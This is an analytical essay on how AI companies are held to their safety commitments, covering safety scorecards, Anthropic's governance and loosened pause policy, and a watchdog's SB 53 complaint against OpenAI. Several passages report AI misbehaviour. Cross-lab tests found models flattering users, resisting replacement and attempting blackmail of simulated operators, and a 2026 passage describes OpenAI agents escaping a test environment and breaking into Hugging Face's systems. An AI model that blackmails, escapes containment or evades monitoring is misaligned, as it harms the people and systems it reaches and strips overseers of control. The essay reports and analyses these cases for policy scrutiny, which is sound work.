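The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the same issue on which it grades companies. Its website lists the index next to Protect What's Human, its multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. One of the index's indicators is whether a company has endorsed the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement, an institute project that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. A company can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute's politics.

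The institute's defence is that independent experts assign the grades, but this is only partly reassuring because staff choose the indicators and assemble the evidence. Its stronger defence is that it publishes the evidence sheets and the companies' survey answers, which lets critics look for bias. The possible effect is also small. If reviewers weighted the ten information-sharing indicators equally, going from an F to an A on the statement would add 0.4 points to that domain and about 0.07 to the overall score. Doing the same on the indicator for answering the institute's survey would bring the overall gain to 0.13. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38, so these indicators cannot explain the order at the top. They could easily explain why Z.ai, which answered the survey and whose chief executive signed the statement, finished 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did neither. The institute would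 still be wise to drop the indicator on the statement, because the damage to its credibility outweighs the information the indicator adds.

Like Wang and colleagues' scoring, the method rewards disclosure. For whistleblowing policies, staff score each company from 0 to 10 on each of 29 points and give a zero wherever they find no information. Google DeepMind averaged 5.6 and OpenAI 5.4, although OpenAI publishes its policy and Google disclosed much of its own only through the survey. Z.ai skipped the survey's whistleblowing questions and scored 0.0.

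But the index relies less on company documents than Wang and colleagues did, because its reviewers also consider press reports and court cases. Meta scored a respectable 4.7 for its whistleblowing policy, then lost ground because it was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir. A company can't offset that sort of evidence by publishing more. The institute accepts that it cannot grade practices that leave no public trace, such as the security of model weights.

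Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release open-weight models, which customers can download and modify, because those customers can add their own safety controls. This is a fair objection to some indicators, such as whether a company prevents users from disabling safeguards by retraining the model, which is very difficult once anyone can download it. But a company that releases open weights can still publish a safety framework, which Mistral promised to do at Seoul and still has not done. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open models also did worst on a tracker that measures how models behave as autonomous agents.

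The panel has only seven reviewers, and fewer may have graded any given domain. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed. If four people graded a domain and one of them changed a company's grade from a B to a C+, the domain score would fall by 0.175 and the overall score by 0.03, which is how much OpenAI's overall score fell between December and July. Publishing the range of grades for each domain, without names, would help readers judge which differences matter.

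Axios also points out that several panel members, including Russell and David Krueger of the University of Montreal, share the institute's worries about advanced AI. A less worried panel would probably have given higher grades, especially for existential safety. It is less clear that the ranking would have changed, because a reviewer who is strict with every company lowers all the scores. The panel's views therefore matter more for judging whether a C+ is good enough than for comparing two companies.

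Finally, a ranking can serve as advertising for the company that comes first. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) opened its summary by reporting that Anthropic had scored highest. Krishan (2026), in *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, described Anthropic, which had received a C+, as "the safest AI company in the world, according to independent experts". The experts had graded company practices against a fixed standard, on which no company scored above a C+, and had not called Anthropic the safest. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) explains the grades better, noting that they do not certify how safely a model performs. The institute shares some of the blame, because its own first key finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind "stay on top".

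Still, a ranking can't avoid benefiting the winner somewhat, because other companies would have little reason to catch up if first place gave them nothing to boast about. First place can also bring unwelcome attention. Krishan's article is mainly about Anthropic's reported link to a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and the index's reviewers had also criticised the company over that link. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said he does not know how the military used the company's system in that case.

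### SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, grades only what companies commit to in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve of these documents on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 50% on one it addresses moderately well, and 100% on one it fulfils to the highest standard. Firm promises score higher than phrases like "we may consider".

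Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, scored 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. The median was 18%, and Canada's Cohere came last with 8%. These scores cover Anthropic's May 2025 policy, not its February 2026 replacement. SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026. It discloses a conflict of interest because it helped to write the framework of G42, which it ranked third.

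The two scorecards rank Meta and Google DeepMind differently, even though the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators for its own domain on safety frameworks. SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead because Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments on modelling and monitoring risks, whereas Google's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The institute's reviewers put Google ahead, both on frameworks and overall. SaferAI's one-point gap is too small to mean much.

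SaferAI's method is easier to check than the institute's because SaferAI publishes a score, a quotation, its reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion. But the method takes the documents at face value, a drawback that Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. A company could commit to an outside audit, earn the points and then choose an incompetent auditor.

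Scores depend heavily on how demanding the standard is. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI 83% for the White House pledges, and an earlier review published by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence gave it 74% for its safety policies. SaferAI gave it 33%, and the Future of Life Institute gave it a C. These results are compatible because the first measured compliance with lenient promises, while SaferAI compared a young industry with nuclear power. But companies and their critics can each quote whichever score suits them.

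A scorecard's individual criteria are more useful than its overall grade because they identify particular things a company could fix. SaferAI calculated that a company would score 51%, almost three times the median, if it copied the best existing provision on every criterion from its competitors. A company would struggle to argue that these provisions are impractical, since at least one competitor has already adopted each of them.

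SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, which gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. Scorecards can counteract this by marking down vague promises, although a few percentage points on a nonprofit's rating probably wouldn't outweigh a legal department's advice to stay vague.

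## Safety-focused companies as critics: Anthropic and Conjecture

Anthropic ranked first on both scorecards. It also builds the systems that worry the people who graded it, criticises its rivals and lobbies for laws that would bind them. Its founders argue that a careful company at the frontier makes the whole industry safer. Conjecture, a much smaller London company, shares their fear of advanced AI but reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

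### Anthropic's founding argument

Former OpenAI employees, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) starts from the premise that the danger of AI depends on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. Since several companies can build powerful AI, one that tests carefully and publishes its safety methods can lower the total risk, provided that others copy it.

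Dario Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and describes how the copying happens. When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, job candidates choose the company partly because of it, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes exert the same pressure.

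Amodei admits that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that a company in the lead also speeds up the field. So the argument depends on whether the safety practices Anthropic spreads outweigh the competition it adds. There is decent evidence that the practices have spread. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first prominent safety framework, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own within nine months. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says such frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. The added competition is much harder to measure. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but a sceptic could accept this and still think that OpenAI and Google moved faster because Anthropic existed.

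### Who can hold Anthropic to its mission

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) reports that the company's certificate of incorporation commits it to building advanced AI responsibly and for humanity's long-term benefit.

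In Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis explains how being a public benefit corporation changes what directors can do. When Elon Musk offered far more for Twitter than its advisers thought it was worth, the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed the harm to the public. But this legal form, which OpenAI also has, mostly permits directors to put the mission first and seldom requires it. Experts told Ortutay that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures whether it benefits society.

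Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of its directors. The company's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as an independent body of five people with no financial interest in Anthropic. The trustees hold a special class of shares that at first let them elect one of five directors, rising to two and then three. Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust became a majority when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. According to the company, the existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", so Anthropic has some say in who supervises it.

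Anthropic's filing on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public also made a limit on the trust's power clearer. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counts five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale. Popular AI (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that a single special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while the trust elects most of the board. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but regards it as a good governance body and not an AI safety body.

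This structure protects Anthropic from outside investors who want faster profits, but it does much less to protect the public from a mistake by the founders. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

### Testing a rival's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and both published their findings on 27 August. Each gave the other access through its developer interface (API) and relaxed some of the external safeguards that normally block risky requests. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

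Anthropic mostly put the models into invented situations and watched for bad behaviour, such as helping a user do harm or resisting replacement. It judged o3 at least as well aligned overall as its own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Anthropic expected to help simulated users with dangerous projects. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, flattering users or going along with their false beliefs. Every model, including Anthropic's own, sometimes tried to blackmail its simulated operator when the scenario gave it a strong motive and an easy opportunity.

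OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at keeping to a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. On questions designed to expose invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. Neither tendency is clearly safer. A doctor checking a dose would want a model that declines more often and makes fewer mistakes, but that model would be little use to someone brainstorming titles for a novel.

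The exercise had limits. Each company used tests it had developed while working on its own models, which may have given those models an advantage, and Anthropic warned against exact comparisons. Neither company tested the other's unreleased systems. OpenAI released GPT-5 before the results came out and said the new model improved on several of the weaknesses.

Neither company had a commercial reason to praise its rival's models, so Anthropic's praise of o3 and OpenAI's praise of Claude are easier to believe than their criticisms. Rivalry also makes access less secure, because a company that tests a competitor's models by invitation can lose that invitation over a business dispute. Shortly after the tests, Anthropic cut off a different OpenAI team's use of Claude, alleging that OpenAI had broken terms that forbid using Claude to build competing products. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder,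 told TechCrunch that the cutoff was unrelated to the tests.

### The criticism of Grok 4

In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, days after its chatbot had posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. In posts on X, Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the missing report "reckless".

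Barak wrote that he had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor. Marks acknowledged that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems with their own releases, but said they at least tested their models and documented the findings. His claim was broadly fair, though OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a safety report three months earlier.

Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. His reply answered the charge that xAI had done nothing, but it also meant that xAI apparently had results it could publish, which made not publishing them harder to excuse. xAI later published a model card, though its rivals can claim only part of the credit because several outsiders had also been pressing for one.

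Anyone could check whether xAI had published a report, so the researchers' jobs have little bearing on whether they were right. Their jobs may have helped them to be heard, because xAI could hardly argue that people doing the same work at competing companies were asking for something impractical.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

Anthropic's leaders had mostly asked governments to make companies disclose more. In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that disclosure requirements were no longer enough. The next month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had paused its own training and might have to "pace the rate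 of AI development".

On 28 July employees of the leading developers published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that companies could be close to automating AI research, that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down, but they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

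More than 1,200 people signed the open letter, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project told Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) that agreement among bitter rivals was a warning to take seriously. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz) gives an early count of 546 signatures from Anthropic (roughly 9.8% of staff), 350 from OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 from Google DeepMind (1.9%). Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, but xAI was conspicuously missing.

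Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superhuman AI likely to kill everyone, thought the letter was "softpedaling". He objected that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security breaches or human extinction, so readers and signatories might understand it differently. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was ambiguous but thought accepting it was worthwhile to get so many signatures.

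On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, saying outright that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown a group of agents pursuing a goal with fanatical persistence. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group could take over much of the internet.

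Amodei's plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators access like an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with countries such as China. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Amodei also explained why he had not supported the 2023 pause letter. He argued that models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control, so extra time would have been of little use, but that current models give researchers plenty to study.

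Two other insiders were blunter. Pachocki said that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). A few days before Amodei's essay, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026).

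### Whether slowing down protects the leaders

Critics answered that the companies asking for rules would benefit from them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but describes his plan as "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". Anthropic was winning the race at the time, and Karpf points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, also wants regulation but would not let Anthropic and OpenAI design it.

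Fixed costs explain much of the worry. If testing and audits cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, and a start-up with $40 million would spend half. Chen (2026) says in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* that neither the White House's accord with AI companies nor the bills in Congress seem to scale their demands to a company's size. Legislators can avoid the problem, as SB 53 does by reserving its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

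A slowdown could also help the leader keep its lead by making it harder for challengers to catch up quickly. Anthropic has taken other positions that suit its business. It did not sign a July 2026 letter supporting open-weight models, which compete with its paid service. Amodei also called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, the practice of training a model on a rival's outputs. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic denied ever advocating a ban on open-weight models.

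None of this proves that the calls are insincere, because a company that believed in the danger would ask for much the same rules as one that wanted to hold off competitors. What Anthropic asks for is more revealing when a rule would restrict Anthropic itself.

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would require outside evaluators to assess companies for catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that evaluators could certify themselves, so companies could shop around for the cheapest and least troublesome one. To block a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do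 to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, though better on companies' security and on automated AI research. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the text translated the company's existing proposals for a few congressional offices and did not contain everything it wanted. He said some of Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new to put into legal language, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino conceded that the wording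 on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

This is better evidence for the critics than Amodei's essays are. The draft made outside assessment compulsory, which Anthropic could easily accept, but made it hard for anyone to act on a bad result. The share filing also supports the critics. Mowshowitz interprets it to mean that Anthropic will not pace itself alone beyond admitting evaluators, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. In September Amodei had written that companies should pursue such self-improvement "very carefully, if at all".

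In his November essay, Amodei proposed a stricter law, with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following it voluntarily. He still thinks a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The proposal answers some of the criticism of the leaked draft, but it will mean more if Anthropic lobbies for it as a bill.

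### How the pause promise changed

Anthropic once had a rule meant to restrain it even if nobody else slowed down. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. The company said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

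The default was to stop, but the promise always had exceptions. The 2023 text allowed for an emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly. A version from October 2024 added that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones.

Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, the company no longer commits to pausing by default. TIME reported that Anthropic now promises to delay development only if its leaders believe both that it leads the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The policy puts its commitments about competitors in an appendix and separates its recommendations for the whole industry from Anthropic's own plans. According to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026), the company replaced the old pause rule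 with promises to publish safety roadmaps, issue risk reports every three to six months, and match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts.

Suppose Anthropic finds that a new model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, and it needs four months to build adequate safeguards. Under the 2023 rule, it would stop training more powerful models for those four months. Under version 3.0, its leaders would also ask whether Anthropic was ahead of its rivals. If a rival had a comparable model, they could continue training, and readers would learn about the remaining danger from the next risk report.

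Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense with competitors "blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company gave Business Insider a similar explanation, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic also argues in the policy that one developer pausing while less careful ones continued "could result in a world that is less safe" (quoted in Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted*, 2026).

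According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. Some have concluded that no developer's safety commitments are worth anything. Anthropic could have foreseen in 2023 that competition would be strong and legislation slow, and a promise to pause is only useful when pausing is expensive.

Anthropic's reason is also hard to reconcile with its founding argument. If responsible conduct by one company leads others to follow, a pause that requires a large sacrifice from a leading developer should be the strongest example it could set. If a pause would just let a less responsible developer take the lead, then the Race to the Top works mainly for practices that require little sacrifice. Anthropic could reply that its new risk reports let outsiders challenge its reasoning, which the pause rule alone did not, and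 METR has since reviewed several of them. The reports are a real gain in openness, but they came with a weaker limit on what the company may do. Anthropic then revised the policy three more times by the end of May, according to its list of versions.

In loosening its promises, Anthropic seems to have followed competitors that had already done so. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections, though it said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would admit the adjustment publicly. Axios reported that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers accused Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta of "moving the goalposts".

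### Conjecture's case against scaling

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in London in 2022. Leahy had earlier helped start EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built open language models, and came to believe that companies were racing towards systems nobody could control. While Anthropic studies powerful models by building them, Conjecture's leaders argued that no one should build them until somebody understands how to keep them safe.

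Leahy and Alfour attacked scaling policies in an October 2023 essay, *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They complained that people in AI safety who privately thought a global halt would be safer were promoting milder policies in public, which made a halt seem extreme. A scaling policy also lets a company continue by default and stop only if its tests find danger, so the company keeps going if the tests miss something. Leahy and Alfour wanted governments to stop the race instead of trusting companies to notice when they should stop.

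Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had defended the opposite view that month in his essay *RSPs are pauses done right*. He argued that a scaling policy specifies when a pause should begin and what would end it, which a general call to pause does not, and that companies and governments are more likely to agree to such a policy. This was a reasonable defence of the 2023 policy, but it depended on companies following the policy when it mattered. The changes of 2025 and 2026 are what Conjecture's leaders would have predicted, but they don't show that a government ban was achievable, and no major government has adopted one.

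Conjecture had its own product to promote, "cognitive emulation", in which engineers would build AI from parts that reason in limited, humanlike steps that people can inspect, instead of using one huge model. Limits on large general models would have hurt OpenAI and Anthropic and made Conjecture's alternative more attractive. Conjecture also had shareholders hoping for a return, including technology investors such as Nat Friedman and the Collison brothers. Leahy could answer that a company trying to get rich from AI would be unlikely to start by asking governments to restrict it, and Conjecture had far less to gain than the firms it criticised.

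Conjecture never became a serious commercial rival to the frontier companies, and it is unclear how much of a business remains in 2026. Its arguments have spread more widely than its products. Andrea Miotti, who once worked on policy at Conjecture, later founded ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Conjecture had little access to the frontier companies' models, so it based its criticism on reasoning and public statements that anyone could examine.

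### Equity, donations and staff moves

Anthropic's links to the organisations that study or grade AI companies go back to its first investors. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. The institute now ranks Anthropic first among the AI companies it grades. Outside experts assign the grades, and there is no sign that Tallinn influenced them, but readers of the ranking should know about his investment. Despite investing, Tallinn has publicly questioned whether Anthropic or anyone else should be doing such dangerous work.

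Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, also invested in that round. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, one of the largest donors to AI safety research. Moskovitz has said that he moved his stake into a nonprofit vehicle to reduce the conflict of interest. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Daniela Amodei, later joined Anthropic and worked on version 3.0 of its scaling policy. These ties are public, but a safety group that wants to criticise Anthropic may still depend on a donor with friends, relatives or money there.

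Anthropic's share sale could make the problem bigger. Ortutay reports that its founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth and that the company has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Some of this money may go to organisations that check AI companies. A group holding donated shares would lose money if its own findings pushed the price down, and one expecting another grant might soften its criticism without being asked. Donors could reduce the first risk by selling the shares and giving the proceeds, but the second would remain. METR avoids both by refusing gifts from employees of frontier companies, but this means turning down what could become one of the field's largest sources of money.

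People also move between these organisations. Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, had founded the research centre whose evaluation team became METR. He left the trust in 2024 to join the US government's AI safety institute. Jan Leike left OpenAI the same year, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic within weeks. His criticism was valuable because he had seen OpenAI's conduct from the inside, but his new job also gave him a reason to prefer Anthropic's approach.

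Karpf expects such moves to undermine the evaluators whom Anthropic now admits to its offices. He has seen Anthropic advertise junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that an evaluator who does similar work alongside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one. If so, evaluators might avoid offending a likely future employer long before they apply. Matching Anthropic's salaries would help only if the money didn't come from Anthropic. A waiting period before evaluators could join a company they had assessed would address the incentive more directly, though it might also discourage good researchers from becoming evaluators.

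## The Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI under California law

When OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, The Midas Project accused the company of breaking its own safety policy and therefore SB 53, a new California law that requires large AI companies to follow the safety policies they publish. The group has no rival product to sell and no access to OpenAI's unreleased models, but OpenAI's safety policy was public.

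### What SB 53 requires

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers "frontier developers", defined as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

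A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including the company's danger thresholds, its use of outside assessors and the risks from models it uses internally. The law does not set the thresholds or specify which safeguards are good enough. A company may change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

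A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The term covers only certain dangers, such as expert help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developer's control.

Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks, and large developers may not mislead the public about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were both reasonable and made in good faith.

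Developers have 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of such incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the state attorney general or federal authorities about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns.

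The penalty for breaking the rules on frameworks, statements or incident reports is at most $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for it, so a watchdog that finds a violation has to persuade the attorney general to act. The law gives the watchdog no power to demand documents that would help make the case.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates models in three areas, including cybersecurity. A model is rated High in cybersecurity if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. The next level, Critical, covers even more dangerous abilities.

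Sam Altman called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). However, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached this level, but treated it as High because it could not rule that out. The model had passed OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its hacking tests. In one of them, a set of simulated networks, it succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex.

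For a High model, the framework requires security controls and protections against misuse by customers. It also requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" if OpenAI deploys the model internally on a large scale. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from acting against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or disabling the systems that monitor it.

The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had triggered this rule and then released the model without the safeguards. Nolan (2026) reported the accusation in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* on 10 February, five days after the release. The group was hardly neutral, since it had campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring and OpenAI had subpoenaed it.

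OpenAI had already written in the system card that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI saw no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

OpenAI also came close to conceding in the system card that the safeguards were missing. It monitored its internal use of the model only after the fact, and wrote that this would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report that its framework describes. The dispute was therefore mostly about whether OpenAI needed the safeguards.

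### Which reading fits the text

The framework presents its rules in a table with one column for risks and another for safeguards. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and does not mention autonomy. OpenAI uses the words "in conjunction with" in the risk column, where it explains how a model that was skilled at hacking and had long-range autonomy might get around OpenAI's monitoring.

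OpenAI's reading requires applying the autonomy condition from the other column to the safeguards column. There is some reason to do so, because the safeguards are meant to address the risk, and a model that cannot act alone for long may not pose it. But the safeguards column already contains one condition, large-scale internal deployment, and OpenAI could easily have added autonomy there too.

Another part of the framework is worse for OpenAI. It lists claims the company could make to argue that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm, including "Lack of Autonomous Capability". This suggests that OpenAI should demonstrate a lack of autonomy in its safeguards report, but the company used the lack of autonomy as a reason it didn't need one. The framework's separate entry on long-range autonomy gives OpenAI a little support. It requires a misalignment report for models with High capability,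 and the placement of this requirement under long-range autonomy suggests that OpenAI meant models with both High capability and long-range autonomy.

AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary that predates the dispute, concluded that High cyber capability would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. That supports The Midas Project's reading, but the word "probably" also supports OpenAI's claim that the text left some doubt. Nathan Calvin of Encode saw no ambiguity. Encode co-sponsored SB 53, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature, so it had an interest in seeing the law enforced.

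Even on OpenAI's reading, the company needed grounds for believing that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that proxy tests and internal experts supported this conclusion. Some outside evidence supported it too. The security company Irregular ran a test that required planning attacks in several stages, and the model solved none of the challenges. But OpenAI's own network tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for this kind of autonomy. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

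The framework's definitions also overlap. It defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out enough steps unaided to realise a High-level threat, and gives a cyberattack as an example. A model that can automate a whole cyberattack would seem to have that ability almost by definition. OpenAI might have rated GPT-5.3-Codex High just for its ability to find software flaws, but it also said that it could not rule out the model's ability to automate attacks.

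OpenAI therefore applied two standards of proof. It assumed the model was High because it could not rule that out, but assumed the model lacked autonomy because it had no evidence of autonomy. If it had been equally cautious about autonomy, it would have needed the safeguards even on its own reading.

The Midas Project has the better reading, but the text is unclear enough that OpenAI could have been acting in good faith. OpenAI could have avoided the argument by amending its framework before the release and publishing its reasons, as SB 53 allows. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the apparent violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets companies choose their own safety plans and change them as needed.

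### From a broken promise to a broken law

To win in court, the attorney general would need to show more than a breach of the Preparedness Framework's wording. The clause applies only to large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI probably met that condition, because it described a large-scale system for monitoring all internal use of Codex, its coding product, through standard tools.

The harder problem is that the Preparedness Framework may not have been OpenAI's framework under SB 53. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* identifies itself as that framework and contains no equivalent of the disputed clause. The document is undated, so it is unclear whether it already applied in February. If it did, breaking the Preparedness Framework might not have counted as failing to comply with the company's SB 53 framework.

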